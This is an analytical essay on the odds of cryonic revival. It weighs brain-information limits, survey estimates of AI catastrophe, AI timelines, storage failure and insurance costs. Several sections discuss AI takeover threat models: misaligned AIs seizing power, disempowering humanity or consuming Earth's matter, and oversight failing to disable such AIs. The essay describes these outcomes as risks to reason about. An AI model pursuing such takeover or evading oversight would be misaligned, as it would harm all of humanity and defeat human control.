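> I(original; reconstruction) ≤ I(original; remains)

Here I(A; B) is the amount of information, in bits, that B contains about A. The rule applies to every method of producing the reconstruction from the remains. An AI can extract information that a human would miss, but it can't recover more information about the original than the remains contain.

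Suppose preservation has torn apart a synapse, and the AI needs to work out whether it was strong or weak. If strong synapses leave more debris than weak ones, a good enough analysis can show which it was, but if both leave exactly the same debris, the AI has to guess. After a thousand independent guesses like this, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible original brains, and nothing in the remains favours one over another. General knowledge of brains helps the AI rule out those that no healthy person could have had, but not choose between two that are equally plausible.

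A memory probably depends on many synapses, so if some are lost, the AI could still recover it from the rest. Merkle relies on this kind of redundancy. He expects reconstruction to take little computing when damage is slight and more as the damage increases, becoming prohibitively difficult shortly before the data become truly ambiguous. Up to that point of ambiguity, better AI can therefore revive people whose brains are too damaged for a weaker system to reconstruct. If a scan of every molecule isn't enough, he writes, too little information is left and no other method could do better.

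In the same issue of *Cryonics* as Porter's history, its editor, Aschwin de Wolf, argues that critics who say preservation causes "damage" should also explain, molecule by molecule, why nobody could infer the original structure from the damaged one. He is right that damage doesn't always destroy the information needed to infer the original. But supporters also need to show that the inference is possible. Nobody has demonstrated it on a badly preserved human brain, and appealing to a future AI of unknown ability doesn't demonstrate it either.

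Merkle expects that researchers may eventually have to accept a fidelity well below 100% and revive people who are healthy but have some amnesia. He suggests filling in common knowledge, such as how to speak a language. Filling in personal memories would be riskier. Image software already invents convincing detail when it sharpens a blurred photograph. An AI filling gaps in someone's childhood memories could do the same, and the revived person would have no way of noticing.

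The limit also affects how to use the formula, because the first factor assumes the best possible technology, while the technology term concerns what people or AIs actually develop. Someone fixed within minutes of death might need only a modest advance on present brain mapping, whereas someone found after a day might still have memories that are recoverable in principle, but only by an AI and a scanner close to the physical limits. The second person's estimate should therefore use lower numbers for both the first factor and the technology term. Using the same technology term for everyone will overstate the chance of revival for the worst-preserved people.

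### Does a cure for ageing imply revival?

Some supporters argued in 2026 that it would be odd to expect superintelligence to gain near-total power over biology but be unable to save a well-preserved brain. To them, scanning and emulating such a brain seemed easier than reversing ageing in a living body.

Scanning a preserved brain seems easier in some ways than making an old person young. Researchers can take years over the scan, don't have to keep anything alive, and can save the data before they try anything with it. Doctors trying to rejuvenate a patient have to change trillions of cells while those cells go on working.

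But a living patient's body does most of its own repair, so a treatment can succeed even if nobody fully understands why. Doctors can also try it on mice, see a partial benefit and improve it. Cryonics Archive's *Cell Repair Technology* compares drugs to fuel additives for a car, useless once an injury greatly exceeds the body's ability to heal. A preserved body can't heal at all, so an AI could discover drugs that give everyone another fifty healthy years without bringing revival any closer.

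The argument for revival depends on what kind of cures one expects from AI. Someone who thinks AI will let doctors inspect and rearrange individual molecules throughout the body should also expect them to be able to repair a well-preserved brain, because the tools are much the same. But expecting only excellent drugs is consistent with thinking that revival will never happen.

Even the first person may doubt revival for two reasons. First, a brain is "well-preserved" only if the memories are still there, and the neuroscientists in the 2025 survey disagreed about whether they would be. Second, a person whose brain was chemically fixed would probably come back as an emulation or a rebuilt copy. Someone can welcome a cure that keeps the original body alive and still doubt that a copy is the same person.

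### Rebuilding people without their brains

People who trust AI even more sometimes conclude that a preserved brain would add little, because a superintelligence with a person's DNA and everything they ever wrote could perhaps create someone who behaves just as that person did.

DNA alone is not enough to revive a person, because it doesn't record memories. Porter thinks engineers could piece the genome together even if only 0.1% of the body's DNA survived, and that it would help them see what healthy cells should look like. He compares an intact genome to factory blueprints that mechanics find in a yard full of wrecked vehicles. The mechanics can't work out from the blueprints where a particular car has been driven. Identical twins have almost the same DNA but entirely different memories, so a person grown from DNA would be more like a much younger twin than the original person.

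Written records contain far more of what makes someone an individual. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits of long-term memory over a lifetime. Someone who writes a thousand words a day for fifty years produces about 18 million words. At roughly one bit per letter, a standard figure for English, that is about a tenth of Landauer's total, which constant video recording would easily exceed.

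However, the records and the memories mostly concern different things. A diary may describe a wedding but omit what the writer was thinking during the speeches. An AI could invent those thoughts, perhaps well enough to convince the writer's family, but countless other thoughts would fit the same diary. The data processing inequality applies to the records just as it does to the remains.

A person might be partly revived from very good records alone, without preservation, if revival requires only the personality and not the memories. Nearly everyone would fail Harris's stricter standard this way. Records are more useful alongside a preserved brain, because they could help an AI choose between the reconstructions that the damage leaves possible. For example, a dated photograph might show which of two half-erased holidays really happened.

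Anyone who counts reconstruction from records as revival should subtract its probability when deciding whether to pay for preservation. If they put reconstruction at 5% and revival with preservation at 13.7%, as in the invented example, preservation adds 8.7 percentage points.

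## How the chance of an AI catastrophe changes the estimate

Nearly all of the overall estimate in the invented example came from the good AI future, so anyone who expects powerful AI has to decide how likely a good outcome is. The example gave the bad AI future a 30% chance, but published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 99%.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

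The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and 2,778 responded. They asked 1,321 of these how likely it was that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Other versions of the question had median answers of 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among people who had given the subject little thought, so the result can't be explained by worried researchers being keener to take part, though they probably were.

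*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of those 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. With so wide a spread, the choice of average matters. The revival formula is linear in the chance of catastrophe, so someone who trusts all the researchers equally should use the mean of 16.2%, not the median.

Kauk also put the question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. But these answers probably repeat what people have written about the risk, including the results of surveys like this one, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

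People who seek out the subject give higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience had a median between 40% and 60% when asked nearly the same question before the event began. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Few people spend their careers on a danger they think is negligible, so high answers from such groups are unsurprising.

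Forecasters with good track records have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast among 88 of them was a 0.38% chance of AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median among 29 AI experts was 3%. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT and leave out disempowerment. Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In another of the institute's surveys, the median for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X".

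Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, at above 95%, and the AI researchers Paul Christiano at 46% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers wild guesses.

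Shendruk (2026) makes Hinton's complaint more forcefully in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk objects that a figure like this sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is true, and a good reason to try several values instead of one. In the invented example, with the other two futures kept in proportion, the overall estimate is 18.5% if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, 14.7% if it is 25%, 9.9% if it is 50%, and 1.3% if it is 95%. Going from the typical researcher's 5% to the 25% of the typical attendee of that February meeting lowers the estimate by only a fifth. The two camps of neuroscientists, who put the chance that memories survive preservation at around 10% and 75%, differ by much more.

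These estimates also cover different periods and define catastrophe differently. A revival estimate needs the chance of catastrophe between now and the day of revival. Hubinger's decade may be too short, and the researchers' question has no deadline, so it includes catastrophes that would happen after the preserved person had been revived. Some forecasts use a much weaker definition of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of experts who revised their answers over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. Scribner reports results including a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 and a 12.8% chance of such harm from false information, which would not thaw anyone in cryonic storage.

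In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but that humanity could still refuse to build it. Suppose someone accepts this argument and assigns a 40% chance to humanity holding back, 58% to catastrophe and 2% to an unexpectedly good outcome. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the overall estimate is about 2%. Two-thirds of that comes from the future without transformative AI, where revival would depend on slow work by human scientists.

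### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, show how to build a probability of doom from smaller parts. These three philosophers ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
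- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story has its own difficulty. AI keeps improving, and people are putting a lot of money and talent into improving it further. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but every country and company has a reason to cheat. Humans and AIs may compete for resources, and humans plan to keep AIs under control, so their goals could easily conflict. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful.

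Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail, so the chance of doom is the product of each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It is 66% if each has a 10% chance of success, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think the 90% figures are unreasonably confident and that the true chance of doom is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance of saving us when the plateaus fail to keep the chance of doom at 5% or less.

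The three philosophers count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice as doom, but not an AI government that leaves people free in their private lives. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe is higher if it includes every permanent loss of human control.

The chance of cryonic revival depends on how humanity survives as well as whether it does. If AI plateaus, revival depends on slower science, whereas if alignment or oversight succeeds, powerful AI is available to do the work. The table applies five sets of probabilities from Cappelen and colleagues to the invented example. It uses the example's values for the future without transformative AI in the plateau cases, those for the good AI future in the alignment and oversight cases, and those for the bad AI future in the doom case.

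| Outlook | AI never becomes that powerful | Powerful AI, humanity survives | Humanity destroyed | Chance of revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 3.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 75.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| Alignment fan | 28.0% | 50.4% | 21.6% | 14.1% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 33.5% | 18.6% | 47.9% | 6.1% |
| Pessimist | 19.0% | 15.4% | 65.6% | 4.9% |

The strong optimist, who thinks AI will almost certainly not destroy us, has the lowest chance of revival in the table. This person is optimistic because they doubt AI will ever be powerful, so they must also doubt that it will provide the quickest way of reviving people. The order depends on the invented inputs. If the chance of getting revival technology without powerful AI is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the strong optimist's chance of revival is 6.9% and the pessimist's is 5.5%. Even so, it is a mistake to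 subtract someone's probability of doom from 100% and treat the remainder as good news for preserved people.

### What each catastrophe does to storage

Some AI catastrophes would affect a storage facility very differently from others. The worst is extinction in which machines reuse the Earth's matter. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how this might happen without any malice. AIs that had seized power might expand their industry until they boiled the oceans, consumed the living world for energy and materials, or took the planet apart. No method of preservation would help, because even a brain protected from decay by aldehyde fixation could be used as raw material.

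If an AI disempowered humanity, people would no longer control their future, but the infrastructure could survive. Power stations might keep running, and people or machines might keep topping up the liquid nitrogen, so storage could last as long as in a good future. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on whether the misaligned AI would choose to keep preserved people in storage and revive them.

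The same notes put the chance of human extinction, given a takeover, at about 25%, and the expected share of people killed at about half. The author's reason for hope is that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. Even a very slight concern for humans might therefore be enough for the AIs to spare them. Critics think AIs are much less likely to have that concern, and one expected about 89% of people to die in a takeover.

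Living people could survive an AI takeover that destroyed preserved people. Redwood Research mentions that an AI with only slight concern for humans might keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains, while it destroyed everything outside. Preserved people would be safe only if the AI protected them too, so a 25% chance of extinction doesn't imply a 75% chance that storage lasts. The invented example used a 20% chance that storage survives a takeover. Doubling that figure alone adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the overall estimate, because so few of the agents left in that future would choose to revive anyone.

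The method of preservation matters most in a war or collapse. Liquid nitrogen boils away slowly even in a good container, so storage needs regular deliveries, which depend on electricity, factories and working roads. A short interruption isn't fatal, because frozen bodies warm up slowly. After a reader pointed this out, Jeff Kaufman cut his estimate of the risk of accidental thawing from 40% to 5% in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011). A collapse lasting years would still thaw everyone who depended on nitrogen, and their tissue would then decay.

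A fixed brain might survive a collapse that interrupted its cooling, because its structure would hold together after it warmed. If it stays stable for as long as Nectome claims, staff would have months to move it somewhere naturally cold, such as Arctic permafrost. But nobody has observed a fixed human brain for a century, and somebody would have to move it during the collapse.

Revival would then require civilisation to recover and develop the technology. Recovery might be harder than the original development, since people have already used up the most accessible fuels and ores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that collapse has a 10% chance of happening, and that fixation raises the chance of storage lasting through it from 5% to 40%. With a 30% chance that the technology then arrives and a 70% chance that someone uses it, fixation adds about 0.3 percentage points to the overall estimate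 (keeping the 0.4 for preserved information). Fixation may be worth more in lesser emergencies, such as a bankrupt storage company or a failed delivery, because the society that would carry out the revival still exists.

### Counting a collapse once

An AI catastrophe could cause society to collapse, so an estimator can easily count it twice. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance, including any collapse it causes, and gives all other collapses 10%. If the two don't overlap, civilisation has a 70% chance of avoiding both. But if this person enters 20% under "extinction" and then 30% under "society fails", counting AI catastrophe in both, the product is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The mistake lowers the final estimate by a fifth. Counting the same catastrophe again in the chance that the cryonics organisation fails would lower it further.

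Conditional probabilities like Kaufman's prevent this error. In the example, the chance that society fails given no AI catastrophe is 10% divided by the remaining 80%, or 12.5%. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.8 × 0.875, which gives the correct 70%.

Another safeguard is to estimate the total risk and AI's share of it separately. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that did this for catastrophes killing more than a tenth of the world's population. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves the risk from other causes.

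The estimate also needs to include failed takeovers. A rogue AI might start a war, lose, and frighten governments into banning anything like it. Humanity would still control its future, so this isn't an AI catastrophe as defined here. It belongs among the futures without transformative AI, but with a lower chance that storage lasts.

### How much room a high estimate leaves

An estimate of revival also limits what its author can consistently believe about catastrophe. Suppose an AI catastrophe makes revival impossible. Then:

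> P(revival) = [1 − P(catastrophe)] × P(revival, given no catastrophe)

The last factor can't be more than 1, so P(revival) is at most 1 − P(catastrophe). Someone whose overall estimate of revival is 85% can therefore give AI catastrophe a probability of at most 15%. This limit doesn't apply to Merkle, whose estimate was 85%, because he set bad futures aside before making it. The passenger who told Kaufman that cryonics had a 65% chance is subject to the limit if that figure was meant to cover every way cryonics could fail, and could then give catastrophe at most 35%.

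An 85% estimate of revival is compatible with a 15% risk of catastrophe only if revival is certain in every other future, so in practice the estimate allows a much smaller risk. If the chance of revival without a catastrophe is 90%, an overall estimate of 85% allows only a 5.6% risk of catastrophe. Even 90% is far above the chance most neuroscientists would give that memories survive preservation.

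The limit on the chance of catastrophe rises slightly if some people could be revived after one. If r is the chance of revival after a catastrophe and P is the overall chance of revival, the chance of catastrophe can be at most (1 − P) / (1 − r). With P at 85% and r at 5%, that is 15.8%.

Someone who gives a high estimate of revival doesn't necessarily expect aligned superintelligence. They might expect people to develop revival technology without ever building superintelligence. The bound also rules out little for the modest estimates that are more common, since someone who gives cryonics a 5% chance could consistently give catastrophe any chance up to 95%.

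### Why the decision may change less than the estimate

Some supporters of preservation, including people working with Nectome, argued in 2026 that the chance of catastrophe is no special reason to reject preservation. If everyone dies, preserved people will be lost along with the living. But a degree, a new business or a half-written novel would also come to nothing, and people don't usually abandon all of these because the world might end. On this view, the risk lowers the value of most long-term plans by a similar proportion, so cryonics stays about as attractive relative to the others.

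This works for choices between long-term plans, but the cryonics fee stays the same whatever the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is c, the expected benefit of cryonics is multiplied by 1 − c. A person who pays $45,000 up front for preservation therefore gets roughly half as much expected benefit if c is 50% as they would if c were 5%.

Which argument holds depends on what the money would otherwise have bought. If it would have gone into a pension that the person expects to draw decades from now, catastrophe threatens both, and 1 − c cancels out of the comparison. If it would have bought a holiday next summer, catastrophe mostly threatens cryonics. Most household budgets contain some of each. Even for long-term plans, 1 − c cancels only approximately, because a degree may bring benefits in five years and revival may take fifty. Supporters concede that anyone who could significantly reduce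 the risk from AI for the price of a preservation should do that instead, but they doubt that many people can.

In 2011 Kaufman expected to pay about $300 a year for cryonics membership and life insurance. He decided that he would pay at most $10,000 a year if cryonics were certain to work. Dividing $300 by $10,000 gives 3%, so he needed cryonics to have at least about a 1 in 33 chance of working to justify the cost.

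Take someone with the same threshold who thinks cryonics has a 5% chance of working if there is no AI catastrophe. The 5% already includes every other kind of failure. They should sign up only if

> 5% × (1 − c) ≥ 3%, which means c ≤ 40%

With no risk of catastrophe, the 5% estimate easily passes the threshold. It falls to 4.2% at the surveyed researchers' mean risk of 16.2% and to 3.75% at the February meeting's median of 25%, and both still pass. At 50%, the middle of the Harvard audience's range, it falls to 2.5%, which fails. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky's 95% would need a 60% chance conditional on no catastrophe to reach the threshold.

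The chance of an AI catastrophe usually makes no difference to people whose estimates are far from the threshold. If the chance of revival without a catastrophe is 10%, the overall estimate stays above the threshold until the chance of catastrophe reaches 70%. If it is 2%, the estimate is below the threshold even with no risk of catastrophe. Kaufman's own estimate at the time was 1 in 567, so even being certain that AI would be safe would not have persuaded him.

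The threshold also depends on how much someone would pay for success. If a person values the life they expect after revival at $20,000 a year, the threshold halves to 1.5%, and the 5% chance stays above it until the risk of catastrophe reaches 70%. A fee of $600 against Kaufman's $10,000 would double the threshold to 6%, and the same 5% would fall short even with no risk of catastrophe. Because the result varies this much with preferences, the 40% figure shouldn't serve as a general rule. It is more useful for showing that a risk of catastrophe within the range informed people now give can reverse a close decision.

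### Whether preserved people can escape humanity's fate

The cryonicist Thomas Donaldson would have rejected much of this arithmetic. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* quotes him as saying that people who multiply their own chances by the chance that humanity survives have already accepted a passive role. He thought cryonicists had a responsibility to take charge of their own survival, and he wanted them to set up offices away from the Earth as soon as they could. He asked why people who had decided to escape the common fate of mankind should be troubled by floods, meteor impacts, major wars or angry mobs.

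Donaldson makes a good point that a preserved brain's chance of surviving a war depends on where the facility is, how it preserves people and whether anyone has planned to move them. It is therefore lazy to apply the worldwide chance of war unchanged to every preserved person. The disasters on his list are also mostly local, and none would affect a person stored on another planet.

A superintelligence might destroy cryonic storage even if it were hidden or remote. If it set out to use the matter and energy of the solar system, putting a vault on Mars would delay the vault's destruction, perhaps only briefly, and a vault in the permafrost would last only until the machines reached it. Hiding the storage works best against an AI with limited ambitions, but such an AI is also less likely to destroy it.

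Another problem with Donaldson's advice is that preserved people can't revive themselves. A living survivor of a catastrophe could hide, adapt and perhaps rebuild, but someone in storage needs a technically advanced society, or at least an advanced AI, that is willing to bring them back. A brain in a remote vault could outlast humanity intact and still might never be revived.

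## How AI timelines change the need for preservation and the time in storage

If superintelligence arrives early and goes well, preserved people spend less time in storage, so fewer things can go wrong. But more people live long enough to be cured and never need preservation. Early arrival therefore makes cryonics more likely to work for someone who dies now and less useful to someone young and healthy.

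### How long storage has to last

The simplest model gives storage the same chance of failing every year. If that chance is f, then:

> P(storage lasts t years) = (1 − f)^t

| Yearly chance of failure | 30 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 3% | 40% | 5% | 0.01% |

If storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, a person who needs 30 years of storage is 15 times as likely to last until revival as one who needs 300. In the invented example, storage had a 0.9 chance of lasting in the good AI future and a 0.4 chance in the future without transformative AI. At the same 1% rate, those chances imply about 10 and 90 years of storage.

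Nobody knows the real annual failure rate. The 2.7% chance of lasting long enough in Robin Hanson's 2024 poll implies a rate of about 3.5% a year if respondents had a century in mind, or 1.2% if they had 300 years in mind.

Someone who is unsure of the yearly rate of storage failure will underestimate the chance that storage lasts if they use only their average guess. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The chance of lasting 300 years is about 37%, because storage would probably last that long if the lower rate is the true one. Using the average rate of 1% would give only about 5%.

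The rate may also change over time. An organisation that has survived for decades is probably safer than a new one. But once medicine can stop ageing, hardly anyone may sign up, and a storage company might have to operate for decades without new customers.

A fast arrival of advanced AI could endanger storage even if humanity keeps control, because rapid economic change might bankrupt the storage company or cut off its supplies. If this upheaval has a 20% chance of ending storage, on top of an ordinary risk of 1% a year, the chance that storage lasts ten years is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. That is slightly below the 74% chance of lasting thirty years without the upheaval.

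### Who lives to see the cures

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive still differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They had shortened their forecasts mainly because METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

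The experts surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected a much longer wait. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The definition was also less demanding, since the AI had only to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in each non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

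There are reasons to distrust both dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both experts and superforecasters had expected AI to advance too slowly, which makes 2050 look late. The early forecast could be too early because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The same team explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

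Cures for ageing and disease would come some time after advanced AI, so knowing when AI will arrive would not be enough to date them. The table below shows the chance that someone who is 30 or 90 at the end of 2026 dies before the cures, assuming that AI arrives at the end of either 2027 or 2050 and the cures follow three or ten years later.

| AI arrives | Cures follow after | 30-year-old dies first | 90-year-old dies first |
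|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3 years | 0.6% | 51% |
| End of 2027 | 10 years | 1.8% | about 95% |
| End of 2050 | 3 years | 7.6% | almost 100% |
| End of 2050 | 10 years | 13.1% | almost 100% |

Most of these figures come from *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), which applies 2024 death rates to 100,000 imaginary people throughout their lives. Of these, 98,027 reach 30 and 97,483 reach 34, so a 30-year-old has a 0.6% chance of dying within four years. Of the 25,811 who reach 90, only 12,710 reach 94. The figures for ages above 100 come from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which shows no survivors of either sex at 113.

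The calculation assumes no medical progress until all the cures arrive at once, which probably overstates the number of deaths. It also uses population averages, but a 30-year-old with terminal cancer may need preservation more than a healthy 90-year-old.

The delay between AI and the cures could be far longer than ten years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a summer 2026 survey about American life expectancy in 2100. The median expert expected 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 today. If that forecast is right, AI will not end ageing this century, and most of today's 30-year-olds will still die of something that preservation might help with. But the forecast is also a reason to be less confident that AI will soon provide the technology for revival.

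### Needing preservation and having it work

A subscriber benefits only if two things happen:

> P(preservation saves you) = P(you die before the cures) × P(revival, given that you are preserved)

In the invented example, the chance of revival in the good AI future was about 26%. If that future arrives on the earliest schedule in the table, a 30-year-old has a 0.6% chance of needing preservation, so the chance that preservation saves them is about 0.14%, or 1 in 700. That chance is about 13% for the 90-year-old and 26% for someone dying this month.

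The procedure works equally well for all three, though a person who dies later would need slightly less time in storage. The 1 in 700 figure is low because the young subscriber will probably live to see the cures, which is a much better outcome than revival. A short timeline therefore supports the claim "cryonics probably won't help me" but not the claim "cryonics probably won't work."

Even the earliest schedule would be too late for many people. According to *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, roughly 250 million would die before the end of 2030.

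### Fast, but not too fast

In the early 2010s, members of LessWrong argued over whether cryonics is worthwhile only if progress arrives within a narrow period. One member pointed out that progress has to come soon enough for the storage company still to exist, but not so soon that the subscriber is still alive to benefit from it directly. On this view, anyone who signs up is betting on both a minimum and a maximum speed of progress.

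Another member replied that this overlooked how people pay for cryonics. The possibility that fires will be harmless in 2075 is no reason to leave a house uninsured this year. Most subscribers pay through life insurance, whose price depends on their risk of death, and they can cancel the policy and their membership when they no longer need them.

The two sides tested this on a hypothetical young person with a 90% chance of surviving the 40 years until the cures arrive. The expected benefit of cryonics is then a tenth of what it would be if the person were certain to die first. But the person will have paid only about a tenth of the cost of lifetime cover by the time they cancel, so cryonics is roughly as good a bargain as before. The member who had proposed the case accepted most of this. Some costs do come early, and membership fees don't depend on age.

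Those fees matter more for the young than the reply suggests. Sparks Brain Preservation charges $45,000. If an insurer adds nothing for overheads or profit, a year's cover for that amount costs about $57 at 30, when the chance of dying within a year is about 0.13%, and about $6,200 at 90, when the chance is 13.8%. The insurance therefore costs $45,000 per death covered at either age. A membership fee of $200 a year (an invented figure) would add about $158,000 per death covered at 30, but only $1,400 at 90. The correction is therefore right about the insurance, but the original objection still applies to any fee that stays the same at every age, and to the hours it takes to sign up.

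Another participant noted that a young person's premium is small because the person is unlikely to die soon, so the value of being revived has to be multiplied by that same small chance of dying. People often compare the premium with the whole value of revival instead, which makes cryonics look cheaper than it is.

The best type of insurance also depends on the forecast. Term insurance, which pays out only if the holder dies within a fixed period, is cheap for the young and suits someone who is confident of seeing cures by 2045. If AI arrives later than expected, the policy could expire as the holder starts to need it. A policy that lasts for life avoids this but costs much more.

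In niplav's cost-benefit model, the value of signing up for cryonics depends heavily on when medicine defeats ageing. If this happens by 2030, signing up is not worthwhile. If the date is 2040, a 30-year-old benefits only by signing up between the ages of 41 and 45, and the benefit is less than $10,000. If the date is 2050, signing up immediately is worthwhile, but waiting 13 years is better, with a benefit of about $45,000.

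Waiting has risks that a calculation like this can miss. Biostasis' *Curing aging does not make cryonics redundant* warns that by the time people who postpone their arrangements need them, they may be unable to communicate, face objections from relatives, or be too ill to buy life insurance. It argues that the best time to sign up is when it seems least necessary. The warning about insurance is sound, but it supports buying a policy early more than it supports paying years of membership fees.

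### Accidents after ageing

Biostasis also objects to treating cryonics as a stopgap until medicine cures ageing, since people who don't age can still die from accidents and violence. The two earlier estimates of lifespan without ageing, about 2,000 and 9,000 years, imply a yearly risk of death between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 9,000. At those rates, between 1% and 5% of people would die each century, and most would die over thousands of years. Some cryonicists add that a person running as software could suffer a fast-acting fault or malicious code, and might need to be shut down until somebody found a repair.

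This is a good argument that preservation will remain useful. It is a weaker reason for a healthy 30-year-old to buy preservation today, because after the cures arrive they could sign up for whatever procedure exists then, which would probably be better. Accidents are also among the worst ways to die for someone who hopes to be preserved, because a fire or a plane crash can destroy the brain, and an emergency team can't be standing by for an unexpected death.

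### If AI stalls

In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would not agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. In that case, nearly everyone alive today would die before any cure for ageing, so almost every subscriber would need preservation, but preservation would be much less likely to work.

In the invented example, the chance of revival without transformative AI was about 3.4%, assuming a 40% chance that storage lasts. If revival takes 300 years and storage fails at 1% a year, the chance that storage lasts drops to 5% and the chance of revival to about 0.4%. A 30-year-old would have a slightly better chance than someone who dies now. At present death rates, they would live another 50 years on average, which leaves about 250 years of storage and an 8% chance that it lasts. They might also benefit from improvements in preservation during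 those 50 years.

A young subscriber may have more to gain from preservation in a future without transformative AI than in a good AI future. The example gave the good AI future a 50% chance and the future without transformative AI a 20% chance. If AI arrives on the earliest schedule, the good AI future contributes 0.5 × 0.14%, or 0.07 percentage points, to the chance that preservation saves a 30-year-old. The future without transformative AI contributes 0.2 × 3.4%, or about 0.7 points, which is about 90% of the total. For someone dying now, by contrast, about 94% of the chance of revival came from the good AI future. These shares depend heavily on the invented inputs. If storage lasts 300 years in the future without transformative AI, the two contributions for the 30-year-old are nearly equal.

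AI is also less dangerous if it never becomes very powerful. If it is only late, preserved people may still be in storage when it arrives, so the delay helps them only if people use the time to make AI safer. Suppose superintelligence comes 30 years later than expected and the chance of catastrophe falls from 30% to 5% as a result. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then rises by 36%, from 70% to 95%. But if storage fails at a rate of 1% a year, 30 more years reduce the chance of staying preserved by 26%, which almost exactly cancels the gain. If aldehyde fixation lowers the yearly failure rate to 0.1%, the same delay reduces that chance by only 3%, and the preserved person's chance of revival rises by nearly a third.

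## Whether people with aligned AI would choose to revive the preserved

In the invented example's good AI future, someone able to revive a preserved person has a 0.8 chance of choosing to do so. Even if AI is aligned, the people it serves may not want to revive the preserved. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the overall estimate from 13.7% to 8.9%. With 0.19, the median answer in Robin Hanson's 2024 poll, the estimate is 3.9%.

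Most steps towards revival fail if one thing goes wrong, but the decision to revive someone needs only one willing party. Suppose there are five possible motives, each with a 30% chance of leading somebody to revive a preserved person. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. That is probably too high, because a loss of interest in preserved people could weaken several motives at once, and a law against revival would block it whatever the motive. A 10% chance of such a law would by itself lower the estimate from 83% to 75%.

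### What a cryonics organisation has promised

The organisation that stores a person has the clearest reason to revive them. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement* requires Alcor to use "its best efforts to revive and rehabilitate" a member once it has determined "in its good faith judgment" that it can revive them satisfactorily and that doing so is "economically practical". In an earlier version, the test was whether attempting revival was in the member's best interests.

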